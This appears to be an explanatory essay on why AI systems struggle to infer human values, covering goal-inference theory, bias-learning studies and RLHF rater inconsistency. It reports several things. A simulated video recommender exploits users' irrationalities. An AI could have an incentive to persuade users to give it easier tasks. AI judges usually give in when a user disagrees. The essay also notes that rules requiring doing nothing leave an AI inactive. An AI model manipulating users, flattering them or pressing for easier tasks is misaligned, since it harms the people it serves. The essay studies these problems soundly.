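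1. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy also generate it, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some useless explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. One gives every action a reward of 0 and has a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
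3. These useless explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and having the planner reverse it back, takes only a few more characters. So "she values lives" and "she values deaths and always gets it wrong" are about equally simple.

(A LessWrong commenter had described the explanation with rewards of 1 and 0 in reply to Muehlhauser in 2012, and asked whether it meant that every deterministic agent has a utility function.)

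Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that a realistic explanation would be more complex than the useless ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The rest of their argument depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but it holds in any language that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign.

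They concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these. They compared this to Hume's point that no description of how things are establishes how they ought to be. People can still infer goals with such assumptions, and they must share some of them, because they judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and moral values matter more than tastes. They thought a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

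Fairly weak assumptions eliminate the strangest explanations. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the woman in the table doesn't want deaths. If people care about survivors and not about wording, she isn't trying to match programs to words. But neither assumption helps to decide whether she is cautious with lives and talk of deaths pushes her into gambling, or she is willing to gamble and talk of saving lives makes her cautious. In both cases she values lives and has a bias, but an AI should choose the sure program in the first case and the gamble in the second.

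The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion from what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, a computer with unlimited power has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open. Machine learning normally rewards accurate prediction, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would only imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, an AI needs a way to identify which of her decisions to improve on, and predictive accuracy doesn't provide one. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". He accepted that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city.

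### Brain data, self-reports and learned biases

The calculations behind a choice can also be evidence of what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read her calculations might learn what she wants. This is a good reason to study brains as well as behaviour. But the example works because the variables in Alice's program have names such as "probability of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so a researcher has to make assumptions about what they represent.

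Another reply is that people can say which of their choices were mistakes, but this is only sometimes true. Everyone who saw Tversky and Kahneman's combined money gambles picked the better one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change how people describe their own values. What someone says about her mistakes is also behaviour, and an AI that relies on it has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Choice blindness gives some reason to doubt that people know their own minds.

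Algorithms can also learn biases from data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred both a reward function and how far ahead people plan, allowing the planning horizon to vary from moment to moment. They tested the method on 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a driving task.

| Method | Crossing: actions predicted correctly | Driving: actions predicted correctly |
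|---|---|---|
| Standard method, which assumes unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

A more realistic planner clearly improved the predictions, but plain imitation predicted even better, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to infer a reward function. This illustrates Christiano's point. The two inference methods produced similar reward functions, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, so a wrong assumption about foresight may not distort the inferred goals much in these tasks. But both methods could share an error, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

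Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that methods for learning people's biases usually assume that people's behaviour stays the same over time. If Plott is right that people discover their preferences through experience, these methods could treat a beginner's errors as her preferences.

An AI could also experiment on people instead of only watching them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, modelled a user who chooses repeatedly among options like slot machines, while an observer sees the choices but not the payouts. Suppose a machine pays out half the time and the user mistakes a fifth of her losses for wins. She thinks she wins 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user of a machine that pays out 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that an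 observer cannot tell two such users apart, however long it watches, and in simulations their classifiers did no better than chance.

They then let the observer force a machine to lose. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias keeps playing because she discounts losses more the more she expects to win. In simulations, the observer could reliably tell the two apart after 16 to 27 rounds. The method fails for some simpler biases. Biechy and colleagues also warned that so many forced losses would drive real users away and that an AI should never fabricate outcomes.

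Their result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's. An intervention reveals more of a person's policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, including how she would react to a rigged machine. Biechy and colleagues can identify the bias because they assume that the user wants to win, which is a sensible normative assumption for slot machines. For the disease problem, the equivalent would be an assumption about how much risk to take with 600 lives, but that is what the AI was supposed to learn.

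An AI that learned people's biases could also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos and earns a reward whenever a user watches one to the end. Some features of each video appealed to the user's preferences and others, such as cliffhangers, to her irrationalities. A system with information about both got users to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off than if they had done something else (an average score of −2.4). A system that always picked the video the user would prefer got users to finish only 46%, but left them better off (about +3). The direction of this result is unsurprising, because Gorman and Armstrong built the model so that giving in to an irrationality brought the user no benefit. Still, a company that measures success by viewing time would have a reason to choose the first system.

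## Human ratings used to train language models

A developer who can't tell from people's behaviour what they want can ask them to judge an AI's answers instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into training in three steps:

1. People read a request with two answers and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives every answer a score, and they adjust it until the scores predict people's choices as well as possible.
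3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The standard reward model treats inconsistency as random error. It uses the formula that fitted Mosteller and Nogee's gambler, with the scores as rewards and β set to 1. If answer A scores 2.2 higher than answer B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 90% of the time.

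Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind this procedure: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the truth. Researchers rarely question the link between preferences and values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 82% used preferences as a substitute for values. Their sample came from papers that cite four well-known ones, mostly about learning from human feedback, so it probably overstates how common this substitution is in the whole field.

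### Raters who miss a swap

Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant the chosen answer on a new page and asked for a reason. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer and described it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. Wu then showed the participant an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

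Only 42 of the 200 reasons participants gave fitted the swapped answer, while 69 fitted the answer they had really chosen and 71 were too vague to fit either. Nine people who had never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire. Many participants apparently remembered something of their choice but didn't notice, or didn't mention, that the page contradicted it.

Wu argues that raters who do not object to a swap corrupt the training data. But the participants had already chosen when the wrong answer appeared, and in ordinary RLHF the developer collects only the choice. A missed swap would produce a false label only if something else, such as a software bug, reversed the label. A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples, and people discovered it only months after the release. The experiment suggests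 that raters would be poor at catching such a bug, but it doesn't measure how many labels are false.

Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. However, this compares different people, who may have stable but different tastes, and Wu didn't ask anyone the same question twice.

### Reward models trained on false labels

To test how much false labels matter, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, then trained reward models on them. The smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at predicting the better answer when 10% of labels were reversed, and 4.5 points when 30% were. But the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much faster. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the gap in the smaller model, and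 reversing 33% halved it in the larger one.

The formula explains why flipped labels can shrink the gap between two scores without lowering accuracy. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, so that A's score leads by 2.2. If a fifth of the labels flip, the share for A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and its lead falls by about half, to 1.05. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which score is higher, and A's still is. The smaller lead is not a disaster in itself, but it leaves less room for other errors, and a developer who checks only accuracy won't notice it.

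Wu then had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests and used the reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of false labels grew, and vanished at 50%, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The top score from the reward model trained on those labels still rose as it chose from more answers, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising score therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence of a better model. The scores weren't random either, as this reward model tended to score longer answers higher.

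Random flips may understate the damage from rater errors, because real raters probably make most of their mistakes on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. But Wu reversed all the close pairs, and a rater who guessed would reverse only about half of them. The flips show how fragile reward models are to errors imposed by the experimenter, not how often raters make such errors. Measuring that requires asking the same person the same question again.

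### People who rate the same thing differently

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of very similar requests rated by the same person. In PRISM, people rate conversations with AI models, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a request is, both on scales that run to 100. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

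Both figures count some sensible ratings as inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers as well as similar requests, and a person should rate a good answer above a bad one even when the requests are similar. A wider count of PRISM pairs in the same paper finds about 54% inconsistent, but the rate is nearly the same for loosely similar and identical requests, which suggests that it mostly reflects differences between the answers.

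The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected four of the pairs to get different ratings. In one of these four, one request asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater had scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Without these cases, the rate would be about 20%.

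The other three pairs are a fairer test because a researcher judged the two requests in each to be equivalent. In these pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One pair was about ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person rated the two requests 100 and 0. The average rating also differed by 15 points between the two wordings, so this was a framing effect and not only random error. As with the disease problem, though, people may not read two wordings as equivalent. In another pair, both requests were about finding weaknesses in an app, but only one included the words "without exploiting them".

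Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories:

- A *non-attitude* is a rating from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater assembles on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive.
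- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task or from misreading it. One person gave 91 and then 50 to a reply that merely repeated the user's words.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the rater values, though it may not be fully settled.

They applied these categories to the 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave different ratings to the same answer from the same model to the same request. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the non-attitude cases, a person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

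These proportions are not evidence about ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. Such a rating could instead have come from boredom or a slip of the hand.

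### Does the inconsistency matter?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings matter because they do not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

That is a large effect, but this part of the study measures inconsistency differently. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random selections of that person's ratings. Someone who thinks some questions about self-harm are dangerous and others are innocent will therefore look inconsistent. The results of the detailed simulation, in which five raters at a time voted on each request, are also more mixed. Limiting the vote to the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts, but limiting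 it to the less consistent half also changed 11. Removing raters made the verdicts stricter, and it isn't obvious that stricter verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

A simpler explanation for the inconsistency is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that inconsistency varied with the wording and the type of content. This rules out a few careless people as the only cause, but attentive people can still lose focus after rating dozens of greetings.

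Another reply is that better statistics can handle the problem, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability and leanings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can work for some constructed preferences. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, they consider it reasonable to train on that as a weak preference for A. But they object that a single model of noise can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. They also think standard models would struggle with errors that lean towards leniency. This second objection is weaker, because a model can include a term for each rater's leniency. However, a developer couldn't use such a term to determine whether the reactor request deserves 100 or 0. That requires an assumption about which response is the mistake, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for behaviour in general.

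### Getting more consistent ratings

The cheapest remedy is to ask raters some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add 5% to the cost. Developers would need such checks because they can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

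But a rater may be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass a consistency test, even if the developer meant something else. Someone who always chose the program with a certain outcome when the options were described in terms of lives saved would also pass. Rewording the question would show that her choice depends on the wording, but the developer would still have to decide which of her answers to use.

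Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get raters to judge the way the algorithm assumes they do. Their participants compared routes in a simple driving game, in which players lost a point per move and gained 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. A rater can compare two routes by the points collected so far, or by how far the decisions in each fall short of the best possible play. A detour to a coin may have more points so far, while a route towards the goal shows better decisions. If the algorithm assumes raters use one method when they use the other, it can learn the wrong rewards.

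| Intervention | People per group | Effect on judging by points | Effect on judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant numbers | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach the method, then test on the same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach the method, then test on a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Even a slight change to the question affected how participants judged the paths. Those who read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" relied more on points than those who read "Which path do you prefer?" In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one method encouraged a different one. Closer agreement with the algorithm usually helped it learn the right rewards, but it learned poorly from people trained to judge by points in that version of the game.

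Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that most RLHF for language models concerns single answers, for which these methods of judging hardly differ. They wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing what people want, and they could check this because they had told everyone what the game rewarded. The same check isn't possible for a reply about slavery or self-harm, because nobody can tell raters its correct value. If people construct their preferences while answering, teaching them how to answer may give them the preference.

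Developers could also replace human raters with AI models. Smart and colleagues found researchers doing this because people were slow, expensive or unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, but argue that preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Neither paper measures how much the leading laboratories rely on human ratings in late 2026, so it is uncertain what share of current training these problems affect.

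AI judges have weaknesses of their own. Wu tested 15 models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since overtaken. When Wu calmly told them they had picked the other answer, nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But some seem to have caught the error only by checking their own earlier text. When that text contained no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu disagreed with their choice and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. More stable AI judges would still need a standard for what makes an answer good, and that standard has to come from people in some form.

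### Replacing preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that better ratings would not be enough, because preferences are the wrong target for an AI with a broad role. They argue that people build preferences out of values and reasons, which a ranking leaves out. Some values may also have no common scale. For example, someone may not yet have a preference between two careers, but a reward function has to rank them or score them as equal. An AI that ranked them might steer the person towards one. Preferences also change, so it is unclear which ones the AI should satisfy. Finally, expected utility theory explains how to pursue a preference but gives no way to judge whether the preference is acceptable.

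"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" accepts reward functions for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For broader systems, it proposes standards that suit the system's social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on.

People's judgements about standards can be unstable too. PluriHarms asked raters how harmful a request was, not what they would like, and one rater still scored one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0. Negotiation has an advantage over ratings because people can argue about a few public rules for months, whereas a rater may spend a minute on each answer. But someone must still apply the rules to particular answers, and a rule such as "be helpful" leaves plenty of room for the wording to affect their judgement.

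Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an AI that optimises its total reward across many tasks has an incentive to persuade its users to give it easier ones. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably affect what people come to want, so designers should limit that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed. Their evidence includes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who left Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised. Both are evidence that platforms influence people, but neither experiment directly measured a change in what people wanted.

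Kanwal and Tran treat a person's preferences as something that changes over time, partly in response to the AI, and propose five limits on the AI's behaviour:

- It should not deepen conflicts between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should approve, looking back, of how things went.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
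- The AI should not worsen factual errors that affect what she wants.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second limit has a loophole, because someone an AI has manipulated may approve of the result. The third is meant to close it, but a designer would have to measure how far that person's preferences had moved, which is difficult when ratings can shift by 100 points with a change of wording. The designer would also have to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change, and that their approach can't determine which changes are improvements without further value judgements.

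Avoiding those judgements leads to inaction. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule from Carroll and colleagues under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in practice few other actions might pass it.
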